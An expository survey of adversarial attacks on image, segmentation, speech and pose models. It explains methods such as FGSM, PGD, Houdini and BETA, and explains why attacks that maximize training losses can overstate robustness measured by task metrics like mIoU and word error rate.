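# Adversarial attacks aimed at a model's final performance measure

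## What an attack maximizes and what a model is judged by

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Adversarial examples matter for security because cars, phones and malware filters use models that an outsider might want to fool. They also serve as a stress test, revealing failures that a model's average performance doesn't show. A model that labels ordinary street photographs well may still fail when a faint, carefully chosen pattern is added to them.

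Most attacks work by optimization. The attacker picks a quantity that grows as the model does worse, then searches for an input close to the original that makes this quantity large. For an image classifier, which gives one label per image, the usual quantity is the loss minimized in training. But people judge a speech recognizer by the share of words it gets wrong, and a street-scene model by how well the regions it marks overlap with the true ones, neither of which the training loss measures. Such a model can therefore look robust simply because the attack maximized the training loss instead of targeting the measure used to judge the model.

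### Searching with gradients

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes a classifier $f$ output a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m .$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image with $m$ pixel values. Nobody knows how to solve this problem exactly for a neural network with a reasonable amount of computation, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the classifier's loss on the label $l$, and adjusted the weight until the label changed. So even this early attack optimized a substitute for its actual objective. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where black is 0 and white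 is 1) reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, although a person can hardly read the digits underneath it.

A much cheaper method came a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, capped the change at a fixed size and asked how much loss the attacker could buy for it. The cap is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$; in the version they used, no single pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. Let $L(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ with true answer $y$. Close to $x$ the loss is roughly linear, and the change that raises a linear function most under such a cap moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps:

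$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient computation. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the method's power to the number of pixels it changes. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and the weights have average magnitude $m$. Moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that helps the attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves any further. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one of the paper's networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

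Real networks are only roughly linear, so a single long step can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many short steps instead and clipped the image back into the budget after each one. They moved each pixel by one brightness level (out of 255) per step, and for a budget of 8 levels their rule gives 10 steps. Researchers now know the scheme as projected gradient descent, or PGD:

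$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. The method increases the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.

PGD owes much of its standing to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote attack and defense as a single problem:

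$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is adversarial training, in which the builder trains the model on attacked inputs made anew against its current weights. A network's loss surface has many separate peaks, which should in theory make the inner problem very hard to solve. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points inside the budget around each of five images. The peaks lay far apart but had nearly equal loss values, with no outliers. From this, the paper conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. The experiment measured cross-entropy loss on image classifiers, so the conjecture carries over to another model or measure only as far as that loss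 tracks the measure.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) collects a few standard terms used throughout this literature. A white-box attacker has complete access to the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer, and an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

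### Whole outputs and how people score them

Plenty of models return more than a label. A speech recognizer produces a transcript, a segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel of an image, and a pose estimator places a dozen or so joints on a human figure. Each is a structured output: one answer made of many linked parts. The network itself produces only scores, and a further step, the decoder, turns them into an answer, usually by taking the highest-scoring candidate. In the notation of Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, who proposed an attack loss tied to the final measure, a network with score function $g_\theta$ outputs

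$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_{y'} \; g_\theta(x,y').$$

For segmentation, the network gives each pixel one score per class, and the decoder picks the highest-scoring class for each pixel separately. For speech recognition, the decoder chooses among entire character sequences, and a sequence's score is a sum over all the ways of aligning it with the audio.

The task metric is the measure people finally use to judge a model's answer. The task loss, $\ell(\hat y, y)$, is that metric rewritten so that larger values are worse and a perfect answer scores zero. *Training Deep Neural Networks via Direct Loss Minimization* (2015) takes the term "task loss" from the structured-prediction literature. The attacks on segmentation, speech and pose mostly use four metrics.

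Pixel accuracy is the share of the $N$ pixels in an image that get the right class:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i].$$

It flatters models on unbalanced images. A model that labels an entire street "road" and misses every pedestrian can still score above 90%. Segmentation researchers therefore prefer mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For a class $s$, let $TP_s$ count the pixels of that class that the model labels correctly, $FP_s$ the pixels it wrongly labels $s$, and $FN_s$ the pixels of $s$ that it labels as something else. Then, with $K$ classes,

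$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s}, \qquad \mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\mathrm{IoU}_s .$$

Each class counts equally, however few pixels it has. Evaluators usually sum the three counts over the whole test set before dividing, which creates a separate problem for an attacker who works on one image at a time.

Word error rate, the usual metric for speech, starts from the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn the model's transcript into the true one, and divides by the number of words in the true one:

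$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S+D+I}{W}.$$

It can exceed 100%, since a model may insert any number of words. For pose, the percentage of correct keypoints (PCKh, where the h stands for head) counts a joint as found if the predicted position $\hat y_i$ lies within a fraction $\alpha$, commonly one half, of the person's head size $h$ from the true position $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{PCKh} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\|\hat y_i - y_i\| < \alpha h\big].$$

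Nobody trains a network on these formulas as they stand. As Cisse and colleagues point out, segmentation models learn from cross-entropy at each pixel, which is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the true class. Pose models learn from errors in heat maps that show where each joint might be. Their speech model learned from the connectionist temporal classification loss, which works on the probability of the true transcript. All of these are surrogate losses: differentiable functions that builders optimize in place of the task loss. Attackers inherited them. What an attacker wants is

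$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(\hat y(x+\delta),\,y\big), \qquad \text{and what PGD runs is} \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

### Three sources of mismatch

**The metric is flat.** Suppose a model scores a pixel 4.0 for road and 3.1 for pedestrian, and a small change to the image moves the scores to 3.9 and 3.2. The attack has made progress, but the decoder still outputs road, so any metric computed from its output is unchanged. The metric changes only when the pedestrian score passes the road score, and then it jumps. Because it is constant between jumps, its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. *Backpropagating through Structured Argmax using a SPIGOT* (2018) makes this observation about decoders inside larger networks, where the gradient is "either zero or undefined" at every point. *Learning Randomly Perturbed Structured Predictors for Direct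 Loss Minimization* (2020) makes it about a model's weights. If the task loss replaces $L$ in the PGD formula, the sign of the zero gradient is zero, so the image stays where it started. An attacker therefore needs a surrogate loss or a search that doesn't use gradients.

**Some metrics do not split into parts.** Pixel accuracy is an average of separate pixel scores, so changing any correct pixel to a wrong class lowers it by exactly $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of pixels, regardless of the other predictions. PCKh splits in the same way across joints. In mIoU, the effect of a wrong pixel depends on the size of its class and on the model's predictions for every other pixel. Metrics that do not split, such as mIoU and word error rate, are called non-decomposable. For example, if the true sentence is "turn left at the bridge" and the model outputs "please turn left at the bridge", all five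 words are wrong when compared position by position, but the word error rate is 20% because there is only one insertion.

A surrogate built as a sum over parts cannot represent such dependence, however smooth it is. Giving up gradients does not solve the problem either. *SegPAR* (2026) presents a black-box attack that uses only the predicted labels and may alter only a limited number of pixels. Its target is mIoU, but it describes mIoU as a "non-smooth, set-based metric" that is hard to optimize directly, so it maximizes the share of pixels whose label changes instead. That objective involves no differentiable surrogate, but it still leaves out everything about mIoU that depends on class.

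**The surrogate loss keeps rising on parts of the output that are already wrong.** This does no harm to an attack on a single label, because a high enough loss guarantees an error. If a classifier with $K$ classes has a cross-entropy above $\log K$, it gives the true class a probability below $1/K$, so some other class must have a higher probability. But when the loss is summed over a hundred thousand pixels, a high total doesn't guarantee that many of them are wrong, because cross-entropy has no upper bound and a single pixel can account for any total.

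The gradient of cross-entropy also gives more weight to pixels the model already gets wrong. Its derivative with respect to the true class's score is $p_y - 1$, which is close to zero for a pixel labeled correctly with high confidence and close to its largest magnitude for a pixel that is badly wrong. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) traces the weakness of cross-entropy attacks on segmentation to this property. A pixel whose true class has a probability of one in a million gets about a hundred times the weight of a correct pixel at 99%. This ratio describes only the weighting, since the effect on the image also depends on how sensitive each pixel's scores are to the input. PGD thus uses much of its budget on pixels where the attacker has nothing left to gain. Something similar can happen in speech recognition,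 where lowering the probability of the true transcript need not add any word errors once the decoder already outputs a wrong one.

### A hundred pixels

In a toy example, a model with only two classes, road and pedestrian, correctly labels every pixel in an image of 100 pixels, 90 of them road and 10 pedestrian. Its accuracy and mIoU both start at 1. Attack A makes the model label 10 road pixels as pedestrian. Attack B makes it label all 10 pedestrian pixels as road. In both attacks, each mislabeled pixel is only narrowly wrong, with a probability of 0.4 for its true class. Attack C makes the model label only 5 pedestrian pixels as road, but lowers the probability of their true class to one in a million.

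| Attack | Pixel accuracy | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU | Cross-entropy summed over flipped pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 road pixels flipped | 90% | 80/90 = 0.889 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 0.694 | 10 × 0.916 = 9.2 |
| B: 10 pedestrian pixels flipped | 90% | 90/100 = 0.9 | 0/10 = 0 | 0.45 | 10 × 0.916 = 9.2 |
| C: 5 pedestrian pixels flipped | 95% | 90/95 = 0.947 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 0.724 | 5 × 13.816 = 69.1 |

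A and B tie on accuracy and would also tie under *SegPAR*'s objective, since each changes a tenth of the labels, but their mIoU scores are far apart. Flipping the pixels one at a time shows why. The first flip lowers mIoU by almost the same amount in both cases, about 0.051 in A and 0.055 in B. The tenth lowers it by only 0.019 in A, because each extra false pedestrian pixel has less effect in a region that is already about half false. In B, the tenth flip still lowers it by 0.055, because every flip removes another tenth of the only pedestrian. A fixed penalty per pixel therefore cannot reproduce both sequences of drops.

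Cross-entropy is a worse measure of damage than the label count. It gives C a total of 69 and B a total of 9, although C does less damage than B by either metric. Counting the pixels that stay correct doesn't change this ranking, because at 99% confidence they add about 1 to each total.

An attacker with enough room would flip all ten pedestrian pixels and also drive their probabilities down, which beats both B and C on cross-entropy and matches B on mIoU. With a generous budget, then, the choice of loss may hardly matter. The mismatch matters when the budget or the number of steps forces a choice between flipping more pixels and further lowering the probabilities of those already flipped. Experiments would have to show whether real networks force that choice.

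### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Researchers summarize a model's resistance by its robust score: the task metric $M$ (higher is better) on attacked inputs. What one would like to know is the worst value that any perturbation within the budget could cause. An attack supplies one perturbation $\hat\delta$, and so

$$M(x+\hat\delta) \;\ge\; \min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} M(x+\delta).$$

The reported score is either correct or too high. A stronger attack may later lower it, and no attack result proves that it cannot go lower. Kurakin and colleagues warned that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification, and Mądry and colleagues warned that one can never be certain a given attack finds the most damaging example. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) notes that a suboptimal attack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which may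 create a false sense of security.

The bound can be loose even for plain classifiers. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, observed that standard attacks are a tractable stand-in for the true worst case, so a defense may end up optimized against the stand-in. Using gradient-free search methods, they cut the accuracy of several recently published defenses to near zero. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) likewise attributes part of the gap between measured and true robustness to the common practice of maximizing a surrogate such as cross-entropy.

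An attack can leave the bound loose because its search stops too early or because it maximizes the wrong objective. More steps and more random restarts help with the first problem but not the second. If B and C were the only perturbed images within reach, a perfect maximizer of cross-entropy would always select C and yield an mIoU of 0.724 for a model whose true worst case is 0.45.

*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating this effect on real networks. It compares several attacks using the same step-size rule, 300 steps and a single random start, so the attacks differ in their objective. One test model was an adversarially trained segmentation network for Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs with labelled objects. On clean images it reached 92.7% pixel accuracy and 75.2% mIoU. With a budget of 12/255 (12 of the 255 brightness levels), PGD on cross-entropy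 reduced these to 53.1% and 23.2%. The paper's own loss, which for most of the run gives less weight to pixels that are already wrong, reduced them to 30.7% and 9.7%. Testing only with cross-entropy would have overstated the model's mIoU under attack by more than a factor of two.

Combining the results of several fixed versions of the paper's loss lowered the model's mIoU further, from 9.7% to 7.3%, and its accuracy to 27.2%. At a budget of 4/255, however, the choice of loss hardly mattered, with accuracy at 89.0% under cross-entropy and 88.7% under the paper's loss. The gap between a reported score and the true one therefore varies with the budget, and it cannot be determined from a single attack. A lower bound on the true score requires a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget can push performance below a stated value.

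## Before 2017: learning theory for scores without a gradient

Researchers training models encountered flat metrics well before those attacking them did. Speech recognition, machine translation and object segmentation all require structured prediction, which means choosing all the linked parts of an output together. Researchers in those fields wanted weights that minimize the task loss itself, so they built surrogate losses and proved theorems about when minimizing a surrogate is good enough. The first researchers to attack structured outputs inherited these results, most of which are better suited to training models than to attacking them.

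The theory mostly concerns models simpler than modern neural networks. A feature map $\phi$ turns an input and a candidate output into a list of numbers, and the candidate's score is a weighted sum of them, $g_w(x,y') = w^\top \phi(x,y')$. The decoder returns the highest-scoring candidate, $\hat y_w(x)$. The goal of training is to find the $w$ that minimizes $\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat y_w(x),y)]$, the average task loss over the data distribution. In the formulas below, $g(y')$ is the score of $y'$ on one fixed input, and $\ell$ lies between 0 and 1.

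### Consistency

A surrogate is consistent with a task loss if minimizing the surrogate also minimizes the task loss; the wording follows Bahdanau, Serdyuk and colleagues (2015), in *Task Loss Estimation for Sequence Prediction*. For classification with two labels, $-1$ and $1$, the relationship is well understood. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, considered a classifier $f$ that outputs a number whose sign is the prediction. They wrote $R(f)$ for its error rate, $R_L(f)$ for its average surrogate loss, and $R^*$ and $R_L^*$ for the lowest values any function could reach. Then

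$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big) \;\le\; R_L(f)-R_L^* ,$$

where $\psi$ depends only on the surrogate. The bound says something useful exactly when the surrogate is "classification-calibrated": at any input where one label is likelier than the other, forcing $f$ to favor the less likely label must strictly raise the lowest achievable surrogate loss. For the exponential loss $e^{-yf(x)}$, their definitions give $\psi(t)=1-\sqrt{1-t^2}$. A classifier within 0.005 of the lowest possible exponential loss therefore has an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best possible one, and a classifier within 0.00005 comes within 1 point.

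Cisse and colleagues know of no comparable consistency guarantee for connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the usual training loss in speech recognition, and say one can at best expect it to correlate strongly with the task loss. The CTC loss is the same whether the probability not given to the true transcript goes to one with a single wrong word or to complete nonsense, even though their word error rates differ greatly. Conditional random fields, an older family of structured models, have the same limitation because they too maximize the probability of the true output.

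Speech engineers use minimum word error rate training to work around the missing gradient. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) describes a system that decodes a short list of likely transcripts, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and minimizes the expected number of word errors over the list. The survey reports a smaller gain for end-to-end models, possibly because they already learn from whole sequences. Bahdanau and colleagues instead trained a recognizer's scores to estimate the task loss of each candidate, which gives a provably consistent surrogate loss. This improved the character error rate by 13% relative to cross-entropy training when they used no extra text to train a language model.

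McAllester and Keshet (2011) use a stricter definition of consistency in *Generalization Bounds and Consistency for Latent Structural Probit and Ramp Loss*. They fix the features and ask whether training on unlimited data reaches the lowest task loss that any linear predictor over those features can achieve. People like to optimize convex surrogates because gradient descent on a convex function can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, but no convex surrogate meets this definition. Under a convex loss, outliers can pull the weights away from the setting with the lowest task loss, even when they don't affect which setting that is. This doesn't contradict Bartlett and colleagues, who let $f$ be any function, so that the model can treat each input separately.

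With that freedom restored, convex surrogates can be consistent for structured outputs too. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017) showed this in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* by constructing a consistent surrogate for every task loss. However, the learner may have to minimize the surrogate extremely precisely. For example, an image of 100 pixels with two classes has $2^{100}$ possible label maps, and the learner might want a pixel error rate within 0.1 of the best. If each label map has its own unconstrained score, their bounds require getting the surrogate within about $10^{-33}$ of its minimum in the worst case. If the scores must be sums over pixels, about $10^{-5}$ is enough. They also point out that an inconsistent surrogate may work better in practice if it gets reasonably close to the optimum much faster.

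### The hinge and the ramp

The structured hinge loss extends the loss used in support vector machines to whole outputs:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max_{y'}\big[g(y') + \ell(y',y)\big] - g(y).$$

The maximum is reached by the candidate with the largest sum of score and task loss. The hinge is zero only when the true output outscores every other candidate by at least that candidate's task loss, so the margin must be larger for a completely wrong transcript than for a nearly correct one. The hinge is never below the task loss of the decoder's own output $\hat y$. Substituting $\hat y$ for $y'$ gives $g(\hat y)+\ell(\hat y,y)-g(y)$, which is at least $\ell(\hat y,y)$ because the decoder picks the highest score and so $g(\hat y)\ge g(y)$.

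Each training step on the hinge requires computing the maximum once, which is called loss-augmented decoding. This is easy when the task loss splits into parts. For pixel error over $N$ pixels, the program adds $1/N$ to the score of every wrong class at every pixel and decodes as usual. With intersection over union, the amount to add at one pixel depends on the labels chosen at all the others, so this method fails. Keshet (2014), in *Optimizing the Measure of Performance*, a review chapter on these losses, notes that other search methods such as branch-and-bound sometimes work.

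The hinge has no ceiling, because a wrong output can outscore the true one by any amount. The ramp loss removes that excess by subtracting the score of the decoder's output instead of the true one:

$$L_{\text{ramp}} = \max_{y'}\big[g(y')+\ell(y',y)\big]-\max_{y'} g(y').$$

The ramp loss lies between the task loss and the hinge and never exceeds 1. As all the weights are scaled up by the same factor, the gaps between scores come to far exceed $\ell$, and the ramp loss converges to the task loss. McAllester and Keshet proved that it is consistent in their strict sense. Each training step requires two decodings, one ordinary and one loss-augmented, and the ramp loss, unlike the hinge, is not convex.

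### Following the task loss directly

McAllester, Hazan and Keshet (2010), in *Direct Loss Minimization for Structured Prediction*, found a way to follow the gradient of the expected task loss without any surrogate:

$$\nabla_w \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat y_w(x),y)\big] = \lim_{\lambda\to 0}\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x,y_{\lambda})-\phi(x,\hat y_w(x))\big], \qquad y_{\lambda}=\arg\max_{y'}\big[g(y')+\lambda\,\ell(y',y)\big].$$

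The output $y_\lambda$ comes from loss-augmented decoding with a small weight $\lambda$ on the task loss. It differs from the normal output only on inputs where a worse candidate's score almost ties the best one. On any single input the task loss is flat in $w$, but over a continuous population of inputs, a small change in $w$ always moves a few of them across a decision boundary, and the average loss changes smoothly. The theorem identifies those inputs and the direction that matters for them. It assumes a finite set of outputs and rules out degenerate weights and feature distributions.

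Each step again takes two decodings. McAllester and colleagues tested the method on TIMIT, a standard set of speech recordings, where the task was to find when each speech sound begins. The method placed 86.0% of the boundaries within 10 milliseconds of the hand-marked position, compared with 80.0% for an earlier system trained with a structured hinge loss. The model learned only seven weights, so this result is weak evidence about training large networks. McAllester and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its performance on 100 held-out recordings, and Cisse and colleagues describe the method as extremely sensitive to that choice.

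An attacker faces a further difficulty because the limit in the formula applies to an average over inputs, while an attack works on a single input. For small $\lambda$, the two decodings usually agree on that input, so their difference is zero and the attack has no direction to move in. Raising $\lambda$ until they disagree restores a direction, but the theorem no longer applies, and the result is just the gradient of a ramp loss with rescaled scores.

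### Averaging over random weights

The structured probit loss smooths out the jumps by adding random noise $u$ to the weights and averaging:

$$L_{\text{probit}} = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[\ell(\hat y_{w+u}(x),y)\big].$$

The gradient of the probit loss is the average of $u\,\ell(\hat y_{w+u}(x),y)$, so a program can estimate it by drawing noise $u$, decoding with weights $w+u$, and measuring the task loss of the output. The decoder does not use the task loss, which need not split into parts, so word error rate and intersection over union pose no special problem. McAllester and Keshet proved that the probit loss is also consistent. Their bounds suggest that it needs less data than the ramp loss, though they caution that the bounds may not reflect the true rates.

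According to Cisse and colleagues, the averaging takes hundreds to thousands of decodings per step to produce a stable gradient. At a thousand decodings per step, a 300-step attack would run the decoder 300,000 times for one input.

| Method | Relation to the task loss | Decodings per step | Needs loss-augmented decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured hinge | upper bound with no ceiling | 1 | yes |
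| Ramp | upper bound, at most 1 | 2 | yes |
| Direct loss minimization | gradient of its average, in the limit | 2 | yes |
| Structured probit | its average over noisy weights | hundreds to thousands | no |

### Why an attacker needs a lower bound

An upper bound $U$ on the task loss $\ell$ suits a learner: if $\ell \le U$ and training lowers $U$ to 0.1, the task loss is at most 0.1. An attacker wants to raise the task loss, but raising $U$ to 5 guarantees only that $\ell \le 5$, which was already true before the attack. A lower bound $B \le \ell$ would help the attacker, because raising $B$ to 0.5 forces the task loss to at least 0.5.

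Suppose the true sentence is "turn left at the bridge" and the recognizer considers only two alternatives, "turn left at the ridge" (word error rate 0.2) and "burn lift that a fridge" (word error rate 1). The attacker can reach four perturbations, which produce these scores:

| Perturbation | Score of "…bridge" | Score of "…ridge" | Score of "burn…" | Word error rate | Hinge | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
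| P | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

An attacker who maximizes the hinge chooses P and gets one wrong word, although Q would have ruined the whole sentence. If the attacker could reach only R and S, maximizing the hinge would lead to R, where the recognizer makes no mistakes. The ramp loss correctly ranks Q first because it doesn't depend on how far ahead the winning transcript is. But it is still an upper bound, and it also ranks R above S.

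When the decoder's output is correct, the hinge loss equals the ramp loss and can't exceed 1. A hinge loss of 4.2 therefore means the output contains an error, but it doesn't show how many words are wrong.

McAllester and Keshet's paper also contains a lower bound, though they discuss it for another purpose. It is a variant of the ramp that subtracts the task loss inside the second maximum:

$$L'_{\text{ramp}}=\max_{y'} g(y')-\max_{y'}\big[g(y')-\ell(y',y)\big].$$

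Putting $\hat y$ into the second maximum shows that $L'_{\text{ramp}}\le \ell(\hat y,y)$. They report that this loss trains somewhat better than the ordinary ramp with early stopping, but they couldn't prove a comparable guarantee for it, and they call it "frustrating" that the loss is zero when all the weights are zero. This is an obstacle for a learner because a lower bound of zero doesn't rule out any value of $\ell(\hat y,y)$, but an attacker can use any positive value as a guarantee that $\ell(\hat y,y)$ is at least that large.

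On the four perturbations this variant gives 0.2 for P, 0.1 for Q, 0 for R and 0.1 for S. It gives the harmless R no credit, but it ranks P above the far more damaging Q because "burn lift that a fridge" wins only narrowly under Q. An attacker who maximizes a lower bound is sure of at least that much damage but may miss a perturbation that does more. Any lower bound that never goes below zero must also equal zero wherever the output is correct, so it is flat over the region where most attacks begin. An attacker must either make the first error by other means or use a function that goes negative on correct outputs. The Houdini loss, which Cisse and colleagues designed for attacks in 2017, is a lower bound on the task loss.

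### The same argument for a single label

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, made the argument about bounds for ordinary classifiers. They argue that in adversarial training only the defender has a sound reason to use cross-entropy. In their example, an attacker chooses between two sets of class probabilities. In the first, all $K$ classes are nearly tied and the true class is barely ahead, so the prediction is correct. In the second, the true class has just under one half and a single rival has just over, so the prediction is wrong. With ten classes and a margin of 0.01 from an even split, the true class has probability 0.11 in the first case and 0.49 in the second, so cross-entropy is higher for the correct prediction (2.21) than for the wrong one (0.71).

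The attack BETA (for "best targeted attack") replaces cross-entropy with the margin $M_j = f_j - f_y$, the score of a wrong class $j$ minus the score of the true class $y$. The margin is positive exactly when class $j$ scores higher than the true class. The largest margin, capped at 1, is a lower bound on the classification error, and because it is negative on correct predictions, it still has a slope there. BETA maximizes the margin separately for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the highest result. If every maximization is exact, BETA finds an adversarial example whenever one exists.

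A small linear classifier shows the difference. It gives an input $(x_1,x_2)$ the three scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, so the input $(0,-1)$ scores 1, 0 and 0. The first class is correct, and the attacker may move the point by a distance of up to 0.8. Maximizing cross-entropy uses the whole distance to lower the correct class's score to 0.2, but the other two scores stay at 0, so the classification doesn't change. BETA moves the point diagonally, which lowers the correct class's score to 0.43 and raises another class's score to 0.57, so the attack succeeds. Cross-entropy is higher at the point where the attack fails (0.97) than at the point where it succeeds (0.92).

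On real networks the effect was modest. Robey and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. They trained four networks by earlier methods and attacked each at its best checkpoint. PGD with 40 steps on cross-entropy left accuracies between 42.7% and 48.4%, and BETA with 10 steps left them 2.3 to 3.6 points lower. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, since BETA takes 10 steps for each of the nine wrong classes, 90 in all. On the final checkpoint of the network trained with PGD, the cross-entropy attack was stronger, leaving 39.5% accuracy compared with 40.2% for BETA. The guarantee assumes exact maximization, which gradient steps on a neural network don't achieve.

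They also compared BETA with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, one of which maximizes cross-entropy. Nine leading robust models were 0.03 to 0.17 points more accurate under BETA than under AutoAttack, so BETA was very slightly weaker, but it ran about five times faster on average. A targeted attack from AutoAttack, given the same 30 steps and single start as BETA, did as well or marginally better on all nine models. The margin objective therefore matches good existing practice without AutoAttack's restarts and stopping rules, but it doesn't reveal weaknesses that AutoAttack missed.

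Training on BETA's examples helped most clearly late in the run. Under the 40-step PGD attack, the accuracy of a network trained with ordinary PGD fell from 45.9% at its best checkpoint to 39.5% at its last, while that of a network trained with 10-step BETA fell only from 45.2% to 45.0%. BETA therefore offers little benefit if training stops at the best checkpoint.

Robey and colleagues write that cross-entropy can be arbitrarily large without the model making an error, but their example needs the number of classes to grow without limit. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, any value above $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ guarantees an error. This may partly explain why cross-entropy attacks came within a few points of BETA.

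## 2017: the Houdini loss and its experiments

In 2017 Joseph Keshet, who had worked with McAllester on the probit loss and on direct loss minimization, designed a loss for attacks with Moustapha Cisse, Yossi Adi and Natalia Neverova. The loss, called Houdini, keeps the probit loss's tie to the task loss but needs only one decoding per step. They presented it at the NIPS machine-learning conference as an attack tailored to the final performance measure, even one that doesn't split into parts. They tested it on pose estimation, segmentation and speech recognition. In most of their comparisons it did more damage than the training loss or needed a smaller change to the input, and some of the gains were large. However, the formula gives the task metric much less influence over the attack than their description suggests.

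### The loss and its gradient

Houdini compares the score of the true output $y$ with the score of one other output, written $\tilde y$ here. In the definition that Cisse and colleagues give, $\tilde y$ is the decoder's own output $\hat y$. Let $\delta = g(y)-g(\tilde y)$ be the gap between the two scores, and let $\gamma$ be a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loss is the probability that the draw exceeds the gap, times the task loss of $\tilde y$:

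$$L_H \;=\; \Pr[\gamma > \delta]\cdot \ell(\tilde y,y) \;=\; \Phi(-\delta)\,\ell(\tilde y,y),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $t$. The first factor is one half when the two outputs tie. It approaches 1 as $\tilde y$ pulls ahead and 0 as the true output does.

As long as $\tilde y$ stays the same, small changes to the input leave the task loss alone, but they do move the two scores, and the probability changes smoothly with them. The slope of $\Phi$ is the height of the bell curve, so

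$$\frac{\partial L_H}{\partial g(\tilde y)} = a, \qquad \frac{\partial L_H}{\partial g(y)} = -a, \qquad a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\delta^2/2}\,\ell(\tilde y,y).$$

The scores of all other outputs have a derivative of zero. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the input:

$$\nabla_x L_H = a\,\big[\nabla_x g(x,\tilde y)-\nabla_x g(x,y)\big].$$

An untargeted attack runs as follows:

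1. Run the network on the current input and choose $\tilde y$.
2. Compute the two scores and the task loss $\ell(\tilde y,y)$. Any scoring program will do, because the attack uses only the value of the metric and never its gradient.
3. Backpropagate $+a$ from the score of $\tilde y$ and $-a$ from the score of $y$, down to the input.
4. Take a PGD step with this gradient, and repeat. If the budget caps the overall distance instead of each input value, step along the gradient divided by its length, not along its sign.

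For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired output and takes steps that lower the loss. If $\tilde y$ is the decoder's output, the loss reaches zero as soon as the decoder produces the desired output, and the attack stops by itself.

The formula is a close relative of the probit loss. Take a linear model with only two possible outputs, $y$ and $\tilde y$, and add standard normal noise to its weights. The noise shifts the score gap by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\|\phi(y)-\phi(\tilde y)\|$, the distance between the two outputs' features, so the probit loss is

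$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\delta}{\|\phi(y)-\phi(\tilde y)\|}\right)\ell(\tilde y,y).$$

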